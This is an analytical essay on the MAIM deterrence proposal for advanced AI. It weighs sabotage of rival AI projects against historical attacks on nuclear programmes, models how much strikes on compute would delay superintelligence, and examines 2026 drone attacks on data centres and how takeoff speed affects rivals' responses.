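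Both governments must see the project clearly and understand what it means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that each must believe that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or decisive, and that its rival believes this too. They worry that some officials may not understand this. A developer might also start hiding its research, which could lead a rival to suspect the wrong data centre and fire missiles at it.

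### Pre-emption without retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney list seven reasons why nuclear deterrence has worked:

- A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line.
- The victim can see it coming.
- The victim knows who launched it.
- Enough of the victim's weapons survive to strike back.
- The counterattack is almost certain to succeed.
- Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves.
- Both sides understand all of this.

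They judge that MAIM lacks a clear red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and that the other three are in doubt.

Hendrycks and Khoja object that this test applies to a different kind of deterrence. A nuclear power waits for an attack and then punishes the attacker, so it needs weapons that survive the attack and must know whom to hit. Under MAIM, a rival disables the project before it can do harm. The leader loses its investment whether or not it learns who was responsible, so the risk of sabotage can deter it without retaliation or attribution. This is mainly deterrence by denial, since the threat is that the project will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja call it pre-emption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though strictly both are preventive.

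This reply answers part of the objection about attribution. An unexplained failure sets the leader back as much as one that a rival admits to causing, and staying anonymous protects the rival. But rivals are supposed to use the small attacks at the bottom of the escalation ladder to warn the leader that it has gone too far. If a rival hides its role, the leader may blame its own engineers or the wrong country and miss the warning.

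The reply does not address retaliation by the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the saboteur does not have to strike back at anyone, but the country it sabotages can still retaliate, and Wildeford and Delaney think this is the biggest problem with MAIM.

Pre-emption also has a deadline. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to compare the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy, and that if it fails, retaliation does damage *D*. With a fixed cost of acting, *I*, striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

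*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π.

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile if the prize is worth at least about 12. At a 10 percent chance, the prize would have to be worth 910. Secure nuclear forces keep the peace by making π very small. In this model, the race to AGI has no equivalent to those forces, because the loser can do nothing to the winner afterwards. MAIM tries to fill this gap by having rivals strike earlier, while the leader is still vulnerable.

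But the trailing state does not know when that time will end. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that a leader that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block any attack, giving it a veto over its rival's strategy. He says MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain from striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja never claimed that the two work the same way, but given this difference, the comparison offers little reason to expect MAIM to be as stable.

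### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

In a 2018 review of its nuclear policy, the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think such a warning might lead China's leaders to accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

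Some American researchers want to make retaliation more certain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses to attacks on AI infrastructure and thefts of model weights. Its examples are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which are much milder than nuclear retaliation. It also calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap, so a rival considering sabotage in 2026 could not be sure how the United States would respond.

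Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology, and need little encouragement to target AI too. They also expect norms to change, since a doctrine of mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This makes covert sabotage quite believable. It lends less credibility to missile strikes on the territory of a nuclear power, because no agency carries out such strikes routinely.

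A rival would be most willing to use the methods that are least likely to stop the leader. Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project but not end it, because developers can go back to a version they saved before the attack. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other in secret, and both carried on at a slower pace. No attack in those games, including missile strikes, halted AI development. RAND's prisoner's dilemma model supports the same conclusion. Mutual sabotage of this kind would hinder the leader but not deter it.

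Stronger attacks work only if the attacker can reach the targets. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that the most advanced work happens in a few very large data centres, which is true for now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites to make those centres less necessary over time. They also expect AI to help developers fix their own security flaws. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a rival would be left with missiles, which would make the standoff much more dangerous.

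Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM may be temporary. They hope it will last some years, until governments can agree on something they can verify more reliably.

### Whether losing the project is a large enough cost

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it stops the programme itself or continues and suffers an attack. If the two losses are about equal, it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

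Suppose that dominance is worth *G* to the leader, that sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, and that a successful attack costs the leader *L* more than stopping voluntarily would have. The leader should hold back only if

*s* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 10, sabotage has to succeed more than 91 percent of the time, and if *L* is only 1, more than 99 percent. As *L* approaches zero, the case Rehman and his colleagues describe, even near-certain sabotage is not enough. Raising *L* to 100, by threatening the leader with much wider damage, lowers the requirement to 50 percent. This is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

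Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a government determined to build superintelligence. Threats aimed at a recursion would push the government towards safer methods, and defending against sabotage would use up money it could have spent on research. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile.

The point about safer methods is their best answer to the RAND objection. A state may lose its data centres, its products and most of its research in a serious attack, but it keeps them if it gives up only the recursion. *L* is then large, and the two losses are no longer equal. But this answer works only if rivals can tell a recursion from ordinary AI research, so it depends on the red line that Abecassis says is missing.

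The claim about hostile intentions is weaker. Developers also harden their systems to keep out thieves and criminals, and a government with no plans for dominance would still want protection from sabotage. Mazarr recommends hardening as a way to calm the race, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for making the American AI industry more resilient for similar reasons. If governments follow this advice, rivals that use Hendrycks and Khoja's test will mistake a measure meant to prevent war for a bid for dominance.

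The model above also assumes that the leader will take a risk whenever the average result favours it. Abecassis thinks that real governments often avoid large risks even then, which would help MAIM deter them. A high chance of losing a huge investment might be enough to stop cautious leaders. But leaders who fear that a rival will get there first may take risks they would normally refuse. Private companies do most of the AI development in the United States, so the government could also drift into a race by deciding not to interfere.

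### Delaney's estimate

Delaney is one of the few people to have put numbers on the prediction. He divides it into three premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it hold:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent).
- China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States backs down to avoid a world war (60 percent).

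The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent.

He chose 70 percent for the first because he expects China to become much more aware of AI's potential, although its officials may still find talk of total dominance too futuristic. He thinks China would have a strong strategic reason to act, but that its leaders would find such attacks hard to begin. The attacks would seem less outlandish during a war over Taiwan. He thinks a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons, and that American voters care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world. The United States would find it easier to back down if China slowed its own AI work too. But Washington might think China was bluffing, since many of China's "final warnings" have led to nothing.

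Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definition, that delay has already happened once the second premise holds, so the chance should be at least 42 percent. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that China attacks and the United States then gives up its bid. It also leaves out the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues most want, in which China's threat works without an attack, and adding that outcome would raise the total.

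He also says that he treats the premises as largely independent. He doesn't need to assume independence if his 60 percent figures really do take the earlier premises as given, because multiplying the figures then gives the right answer however closely the premises are related. If the figures are instead his overall estimates for each premise, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent, depending on how the premises are correlated.

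More realistic correlations move the result less. Suppose there is an even chance that both governments take superintelligence very seriously. If they do, the three premises are 90, 80 and 80 percent likely. Otherwise they are 50, 40 and 40 percent likely. The averages match Delaney's figures, but the chance that all three hold rises to 33 percent. Taking superintelligence seriously might also make the United States less willing to give it up. If the chance of backing down is instead 40 percent when both governments are convinced and 80 percent when they are not, the chance that all three hold is 22 percent.

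Changing the premises themselves has a larger effect. Apart from Delaney's own figures, the numbers below are illustrations.

| Case | China expects to lose its power | China acts | United States yields | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimate | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| China stays sceptical | 35% | 60% | 60% | 13% |
| US threatens retaliation and China believes it | 70% | 40% | 30% | 8% |
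| Visible recursion | 90% | 90% | 60% | 49% |
| Visible recursion, more determined US | 90% | 90% | 40% | 32% |

If the three premises were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 79 percent to give MAIM an even chance.

The 2026 contributions mostly concern which row is closest to the truth. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would offer one country absolute power. His view and the lack of alarm so far among China's leaders favour the sceptical row for now, although Delaney's estimate is about what China will believe later. If Mazarr is right about the small steps, MAIM would rarely operate, but there would also be less dominance for it to prevent.

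Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war if it clearly saw a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis when it risked nuclear war. That would move the estimate towards the last two rows, where the chance that the United States gives up its bid is still at most 50%.

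## How long attacks can delay a weapons or AI programme

Sabotage helps a state that is falling behind only if it delays the rival for long enough. No government is publicly known to have attacked a frontier AI project to slow it down, so the best evidence comes from nuclear weapons programmes, which states have raided, bombed and hacked since the Second World War.

### Who attacks nuclear programmes, and why

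*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The study found that governments attacked when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave more aggressively once it had them. These governments were willing to accept substantial costs, and the study found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held them back.

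Individual cases fit that last finding less well, since the expected consequences of an attack can evidently decide a particular case even if they do not explain the overall pattern. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because the consequences of an attack looked too severe. India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but held back partly because officials feared international condemnation.

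Most of the bombing took place during wars that had already begun. Outside such wars, Fuhrmann counts only a handful of attacks, and every non-nuclear state that suffered one was undemocratic. However, attacks may be getting more common, based on the rising trend Horschig found in *Turning a Blind Eye* using a newer dataset he assembled of preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023. At least four countries have also captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national programmes, according to Inkstick's *The long history of assassinating nuclear scientists*.

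### How much time the attacks bought

President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Fuhrmann reports that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by Taiwanese agents. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that even a successful attack would shut the facilities down for only a few years, perhaps four or five. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb that October.

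Some attacks caused much shorter delays. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in November 1943, and set back production by a few months. The Allies got a lasting result only because they kept attacking, and saboteurs sank the ferry when Germany tried to move the heavy water.

Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the most disputed case. Iraq lost the centrepiece of its nuclear programme, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the raid also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq had to take a slower technical route, and the new programme was badly run, but ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb. Richard Betts, an American strategist, had argued in 2006 that there was no evidence the raid caused any delay. The raid's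 defenders can reply that Iraq might have started a weapons programme anyway and, with a working reactor, finished sooner.

The case shows why the damage alone does not determine the delay. Suppose that a programme has *W* years of work left at its current pace, that an attack adds *A* years of work, and that the government then multiplies its effort by *m*. The delay is

(*W* + *A*) / *m* − *W*.

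If *W* is 10 and *A* is 3, an attack that leaves effort unchanged delays the programme by three years. If the government works 30 percent harder, there is no delay. If it doubles its effort, it finishes three and a half years earlier than it would have without the attack.

The clearest success was Israel's attack on Syria in 2007. Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet started up. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and there is no public evidence that it tried again. Civil war broke out less than four years later, so it is hard to know how long the delay would otherwise have lasted. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility and that neither was about to build a weapon. Programmes with many sites are harder to stop. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites heavily but missed several because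 it did not know they existed.

Stuxnet, the best-known case of cyber sabotage, was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced about a thousand centrifuges around that time. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated the delay at eighteen months to two years. He also reported that some experts doubted this because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher then in London, argued that Iran had even become better at enrichment over the same period. Sabotage can keep working for some time if nobody recognises it as an attack, but Stuxnet lost most of its value once Iran knew what to look for.

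### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States have since done far more damage to Iran's programme than Stuxnet did. In twelve days in June 2025, they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running, according to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). In early estimates, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months in a leaked assessment, while a Pentagon spokesman put it at one to two years.

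Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council on 27 October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged sites since June 2025 (Associated Press, *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes*, 2026). Measured by how long the plants stay out of action, the delay has already reached sixteen months, well beyond the lowest estimate. But it is no longer the effect of one attack, because the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and bombed nuclear sites again. Iran has therefore had good reason not to rebuild where its enemies are watching.

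Iran may also be able to build a bomb without those plants. Before the first attack, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. That is enough for ten weapons by an IAEA measure, if Iran enriches it further. The agency has been unable to check the stockpile since the attack, and Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that Iran may still have it.

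Iran may also still have an enrichment plant, although the attacks destroyed the ones that inspectors could watch. It told the IAEA about a new plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day and they have still not seen the plant. In November the agency said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear expert interviewed in Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), thinks the strikes delayed Iran significantly but that it still has what it needs to rebuild.

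The delay has not yet produced a settlement. US intelligence analysts concluded in July that continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In October, seven months into the war, Vice President JD Vance was still demanding that Iran reduce its enrichment capacity.

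### A model of strikes on AI hardware

AI differs from these programmes because the target grows so quickly. A model published in 2026 estimates how much attacks on computing hardware would delay superintelligence in the United States or China. It measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the computing needed to train an AI system of a given ability, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

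The model starts with an assumed amount of effective compute needed to reach a milestone such as superintelligence, based on scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It then projects each country's hardware from a forecast of world chip supply and Epoch AI's data on large data centres. China's share of the world's compute starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent as the United States closes off imports, smuggling and foreign rentals. Software also improves, at a rate that depends partly on the compute available for research. A strike removes some of a country's hardware, and the delay is how much later the country reaches the milestone than it would have without the strike.

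The mildest scenario is an attack on either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of a country's existing compute turns out to have little effect, because most of the compute that matters has not been built yet. Some simple arithmetic, separate from the model, shows why. Suppose that compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and that a strike destroys a fraction *L* of it while chip production continues. After *t* years, the country has *g*ᵗ − *L* times its original compute, and its hardware is behind schedule by

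*t* − log(*g*ᵗ − *L*) / log *g* years.

The table uses growth of 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which worldwide sales have been rising, and 1.5-fold a year for comparison.

| Time since the strike | Half destroyed, 2.5-fold growth | 90% destroyed, 2.5-fold growth | 90% destroyed, 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months behind | 30 months behind | 68 months behind |
| 6 months | 5 | 11 | 39 |
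| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 27 |
| 2 years | 1 | 2 | 15 |

At the faster rate, a country that loses 90 percent of its compute regains its original amount in about eight months. The table leaves out the research the country could not do in the meantime, which would add to the delay.

In the model, the longest delay from attacking chip production is almost ten times the longest delay from attacking data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build. If production stopped for three years and then resumed at its old level and rate of growth, the country's hardware would stay three years behind schedule, whereas the effect of a single strike on data centres fades. Attacking chip production works best early, while the country still needs many more chips than it has. By the time its models are visibly dangerous, it may already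 own most of the hardware it needs to complete its programme.

In the second scenario, the attacker hits both data centres and chip supply. This does not increase the maximum delay much, but the attack stays effective for longer because a country that has lost its chips depends more on new ones.

In the third scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the existing compute and then 90 percent of whatever the country installs each month. This slows research much more. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so losing most of the second half of its compute slows a project far more than losing the first half. The attacker would also have to bomb a nuclear power's homeland for years.

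In the scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by three years at most. Researchers still have the algorithms they have already discovered and can keep improving them on the chips that survive. The modeller suggests a rough range of one to five years for attacks in general and concludes that they can delay a determined state but not stop it.

A three-year delay could still be very useful to a rival that is only nine months behind. How much the rival gains depends on how the leader responds.

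### Why pooling offsets the loss

After a major attack, a government could take over the country's surviving compute and give it to the leading AI project. The model assumes that the project would receive 90 percent of both the surviving compute and new hardware, and would use all of it for research. This reallocation would nearly cancel the delay from a combined attack on data centres and chip supply.

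Pooling has such a large effect because the leading company normally controls only part of the country's compute and uses some of that to serve customers. Suppose it owns a quarter of American compute and spends 37 percent of that on customers, the model's starting value. The leader's research then uses only about 16 percent of the country's compute. If an attack destroys half the total and the government pools the rest, the leader's research gets 45 percent of the country's original compute, nearly three times what it had before. The attacker would have to destroy more than 82 percent to leave the leading project with less than it started with.

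An attack on chip supply alone could speed up the AI programme it was meant to slow. If China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, it might frighten Washington into pooling chips that companies would otherwise have used for chatbots and office software. In the example above, the leading project's research compute would jump almost sixfold. Without the blockade, it would have taken nearly two years to reach that level at 2.5-fold annual growth. Braut-Hegghammer described the same effect at Osirak, though *m* is much larger in this example.

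The calculation probably overstates how well pooling would work. Companies use different chips and software, and moving research to unfamiliar machines takes time. Businesses and hospitals that rely on AI would lose access to it, perhaps during a war. A government that believed superintelligence was close might also pool its compute whether or not anyone attacked. If so, pooling would bring both dates forward, and the project would lose a larger share of its planned compute in an attack.

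### Why China would find it harder

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so China would have far more to destroy. The modeller expects a serious attack by either country to involve several dozen sites, but China would have to hit more sites than the United States would, and its forces are less able to operate far from home.

China would also damage its own AI industry if it attacked the supply chain for American-designed chips made in Taiwan, because its companies still depend on those chips.

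The United States could then hit back. Suppose China is nine months behind and an attack delays American AI by twelve months. China would then be three months ahead. If the United States hit back and delayed China by twelve months, it would regain its nine-month lead. But China has less compute and fewer large sites, so a counterattack of the same size would probably delay China for longer and leave it further behind than it was at the start.

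The United States therefore has the better means of attack, but China has more reason to attack because it is behind. A small attack that caused a long delay would suit China best, since China could carry it out covertly or present it as a limited warning. If the model is right, however, no small attack on hardware would cause a long delay.

### What the model takes for granted

The results assume that the country under attack keeps paying for new hardware on the original schedule. The largest American technology companies will spend about 2 percent of national output on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Most of that is private money invested for profit. Investors and insurers would be much less willing to risk money on buildings that a foreign military was trying to destroy. The government could take over the spending, and Congress has paid far more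 than 2 percent of national output for past wars. But it would have to make that decision quickly, while also repairing power supplies and perhaps fighting. Any delay in funding would add directly to the delay in AI.

Growth matters even more. In the table, a country whose growth slows from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold is more than two years behind a year after the strike, instead of six months. Limits on power and permits could slow growth without any attack. A war over AI would probably slow it too, by disrupting the chip trade even if nobody bombed a factory.

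How much slower compute growth delays AI depends on where better algorithms come from. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that they come from experiments that need compute. It measures ability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete. On this assumption, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In one illustration, a slowdown moves the date when AI can succeed at month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. Those forecasts may already be outdated, but a four-year delay from slower growth alone is longer than any the strike model finds for an attack in the final year. The assumption rules out an intelligence recursion driven by software alone, the case where attacks on hardware would matter least.

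The model gives cyberattacks no lasting effect, on the grounds that each one reveals a flaw the victim can then fix, and that companies would isolate their most important systems after a few serious incidents. Stuxnet partly supports this. But a saboteur who stayed hidden, or who made researchers distrust their own results, might slow a project for a long time without destroying any chips. Nobody has good evidence on how long, and governments are more likely to try covert sabotage than any other form of attack.

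A cyberattack that stops research but leaves the hardware intact should delay later advances less than imminent ones, for much the same reason as a strike on data centres. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a laboratory that pauses while its compute keeps growing then progresses faster than it would have at the same level of ability without the pause. With 2.5-fold annual growth, a year-long stop delays an advance that was about to happen by the full year, one due a year later by about six months, and one due two years later by about three months. A saboteur would therefore gain most by stopping a project just before an important advance, if it could tell when that was.

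Finally, the model assumes that the defender can still buy or make replacements. An attack would cause a much longer delay if nobody would resupply the country. MIRI recalls an earlier proposal for countries to agree to limit AI development and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. If the main chip producers had all joined the agreement, a lone violator could not replace its losses in eight months.

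### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

Large data centres came under attack sooner than most writers on this subject expected. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain with a near miss. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon.

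The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, as Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported. Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the attacks took two of them offline. The attacks disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but did not say whether the attacks affected it.

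Amazon at first expected restoring power to the damaged UAE sites to take at least a day, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company soon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage. Amazon gave no date for full service.

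Hendrycks and colleagues were evidently right that data centres are exposed. Iran, whose military is far weaker than China's, put several out of action in one morning. Amazon had built its safeguards for ordinary failures, and they were not enough when two zones went down together. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that the cloud runs in physical locations that drones can hit.

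The attacks are much weaker evidence that such strikes could hold back an AI leader. The sites mainly ran ordinary business services, and there is no sign that their loss delayed any frontier model. They were also within easy range of Iran, unlike data centres in Texas or Virginia. Iran was already at war with the United States, so hitting a few more American targets added little to its risks, whereas China would have to start a war to do the same.

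Iran's Revolutionary Guards then named 18 American and allied companies as legitimate targets on 1 April, and two days later a spokesman threatened the Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the newsletter Memorandum. The campus is part of the UAE's 2025 deal with Washington. If Iran destroyed a full year of the chip imports that the deal allows, the loss would equal about 8 percent of Nvidia's expected 2026 chip production, or roughly one month's output.

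## How the speed of takeoff changes the result

An attack that would delay an AI leader by a year is useless if the leader has already gained a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals have to detect a warning, decide what to do and act before then. Takeoff speed largely determines how long they have, counting from the first warning they could recognise.

How quickly rivals can act depends on which response they choose. A cyberattack may take only days if spies already have access to the leader's systems, and much longer if they do not. President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba six days after he first saw photographs of Soviet missiles there, but those photographs were unmistakable. Evidence about an AI project would be harder to interpret, and officials who doubted that AI could overpower their country would argue about it for longer. The cases below assume a response time of six months,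 which is a guess because no government is known to have gone through the process.

### How a recursion stretches a lead

If rivals take six months to prepare their response, the leader makes six months of progress in that time at the ordinary pace of research. If an intelligence recursion made research ten times faster, the leader would make five years' worth. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. The first is the same tenfold speedup, while the second is a 120-fold speedup that would produce sixty years' worth of progress in six months.

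The gap in ability between the leader and the follower widens in the same way, but it narrows again if the leader's progress slows while the follower's is still speeding up. The leader therefore has to use its advantage to gain something lasting, such as a way to disable its rivals' weapons, before the gap narrows.

### Three takeoffs and a six-month response

The table applies a six-month response to takeoffs of three different lengths. It assumes that the follower is nine months behind and goes through takeoff at the same speed, and it measures positions in calendar time.

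| Length of takeoff | Leader when the response takes effect | Follower when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Finished five months earlier | Eight months from starting |
| One year | Halfway through | A quarter of the way through |
| Five years | A tenth of the way through | 85 percent of the way through |

In a one-month takeoff, any response that waits for the warning comes too late. Cutting the response time in half would not help.

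In a one-year takeoff, an attack can still matter, but a follower nine months behind can overtake only if the attack delays the leader by more than nine months. Strikes on hardware might cause a delay of roughly one to five years, though the leader could cancel much of it by pooling its surviving chips. A delay of less than nine months only narrows the gap. A four-month delay, for example, would leave the follower five months behind, which at a tenfold pace equals more than four years of ordinary progress.

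If the pace of research doubles every two months, the leader will have made only a ninth of the year's progress after six months. This helps an attacker, because most of the dangerous work is still to come. But the project also looks much less alarming while an attack could still stop it than it will a few months later.

In a five-year takeoff, rivals have time to copy methods, steal models and build chips, and to try another response if the first fails. The follower is most of the way through its own takeoff when the leader finishes, so the leader's advantage may never become decisive. Rivals might then keep up without attacking.

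### Whether any response can be fast enough

Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, writes that waiting for a recursion before responding would require "a level of monitoring fidelity and response speed that seems practically unattainable". Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean that a recursion might last days to weeks, though his essay gives no figure. His argument does not need one, because rivals cannot know in advance how long a takeoff will last, and a decisive advantage is permanent by definition. A response fast enough for three takeoffs out of four would still leave a one-in-four chance of irreversible defeat.

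Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they think would give rivals plenty of time. But that range includes takeoffs that would end before rivals could complete a six-month response, as well as much slower ones. They also argue in the same essay that a recursion could give a developer an overwhelming advantage soon after it began. Their proposal works only if a recursion is fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to stop it.

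Delaney, writing for IAPS, thinks takeoff will probably fall in this middle range. If it is too fast, it may catch China unawares, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. He expects it to take between months and years, which would probably give China time to notice and respond. A large breakthrough in algorithms could still cause a sudden jump, but that would surprise him because progress has been so steady. He adds that China could also be caught unawares because influential people there are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may be working on other designs when the American models take off.

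If a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the inspections they propose could help states enforce earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Earlier red lines would start the first clock sooner, which helps at any takeoff speed, but governments would have to agree to inspections while the danger still looks remote.

### Attacking before the evidence arrives

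Rivals that expect a fast takeoff can attack a project because of what it might become, without waiting for the warning. The faster they expect the takeoff to be, the more reason they have to do so.

A simple model shows how this works. Let *q* be the chance that a project will produce a decisive advantage if nobody stops it, and *f* the chance that, if it does, the takeoff will be too fast to stop after a warning. Losing costs *V*. An attack costs *c* and, to keep things simple, always succeeds. A state that attacks now pays *c* for certain. A state that waits pays nothing if the project fails, *c* if the warning comes in time and *V* if it does not. Attacking now is the cheaper choice if

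*c* < *q* × (*f* × *V* + (1 − *f*) × *c*).

Suppose that *q* is 20 percent and that losing would be ten times as bad for a state as attacking. The state should wait if it sees a 10 percent chance of a fast takeoff but attack immediately if it sees a 50 percent chance, even though the evidence about the project is the same in both cases. The tipping point is about 44 percent. Four out of five of these early attacks would hit projects that were never going to produce dominance.

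The harm a state would suffer from attacking matters just as much. If that harm were half as bad as losing, a state with *q* at 20 percent should wait however fast it expected the takeoff to be. Fear of a fast takeoff is therefore more likely to bring forward covert sabotage than open war. There may be exceptions, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia is one. A country with a weak AI programme might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

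A state could also respond faster by preparing an attack in advance and deciding what would trigger it. The response time would then be little more than the time needed to detect the trigger. But officials would have less time to discover that they had mistaken an ordinary training run for the trigger.

All this weakens the claim that a fast takeoff defeats any response. Rivals who expected a fast takeoff could attack years before it began. It would be most likely to succeed if it surprised them, and for now most of China's leaders do not seem to expect one.

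### Whether a slow takeoff is safe for rivals

Delaney's suggestion that a slow takeoff might never produce a decisive advantage is reasonable if dominance comes from a sudden leap in weapons or software. But a country could also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else for long enough.

The United States produces at least a quarter of the world's output. If AI raised its growth to 10 percent a year while the rest of the world grew at 3 percent, it would produce more than all other countries combined after about seventeen years. At 30 percent a year, it would take less than five. No large economy has ever grown that fast for years, and such growth could happen only if AI and robots did most of the work, including building more chips, power plants and robots. But with that growth, the United States would outproduce the rest of the world within a five-year takeoff, without a secret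 project or superweapon.

Other countries could adopt the same technology a little later, but whether that protects them depends on whether growth keeps accelerating. Suppose two countries start out equal and one follows the other's path a year behind. If output doubles every twenty years, the follower always has about 97 percent of the leader's output. If output doubles every year, the follower has half, and if it doubles every three months, only a sixteenth. The same delay therefore leaves the follower with a smaller fraction of the leader's output as growth speeds up.

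A slow takeoff also makes a preventive attack less likely. In the earlier example from Powell's model, a state attacked only if its rival's chance of winning was about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. A takeoff that raised the leader's chance of winning by 40 points in one year could therefore start a war. The same 40-point rise spread evenly over five years would not, provided that the leader made concessions along the way, because each year's rise would be only 8 points.

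Even a rival that wanted to resist might not know when to start, because each year's change would look like ordinary economic growth.

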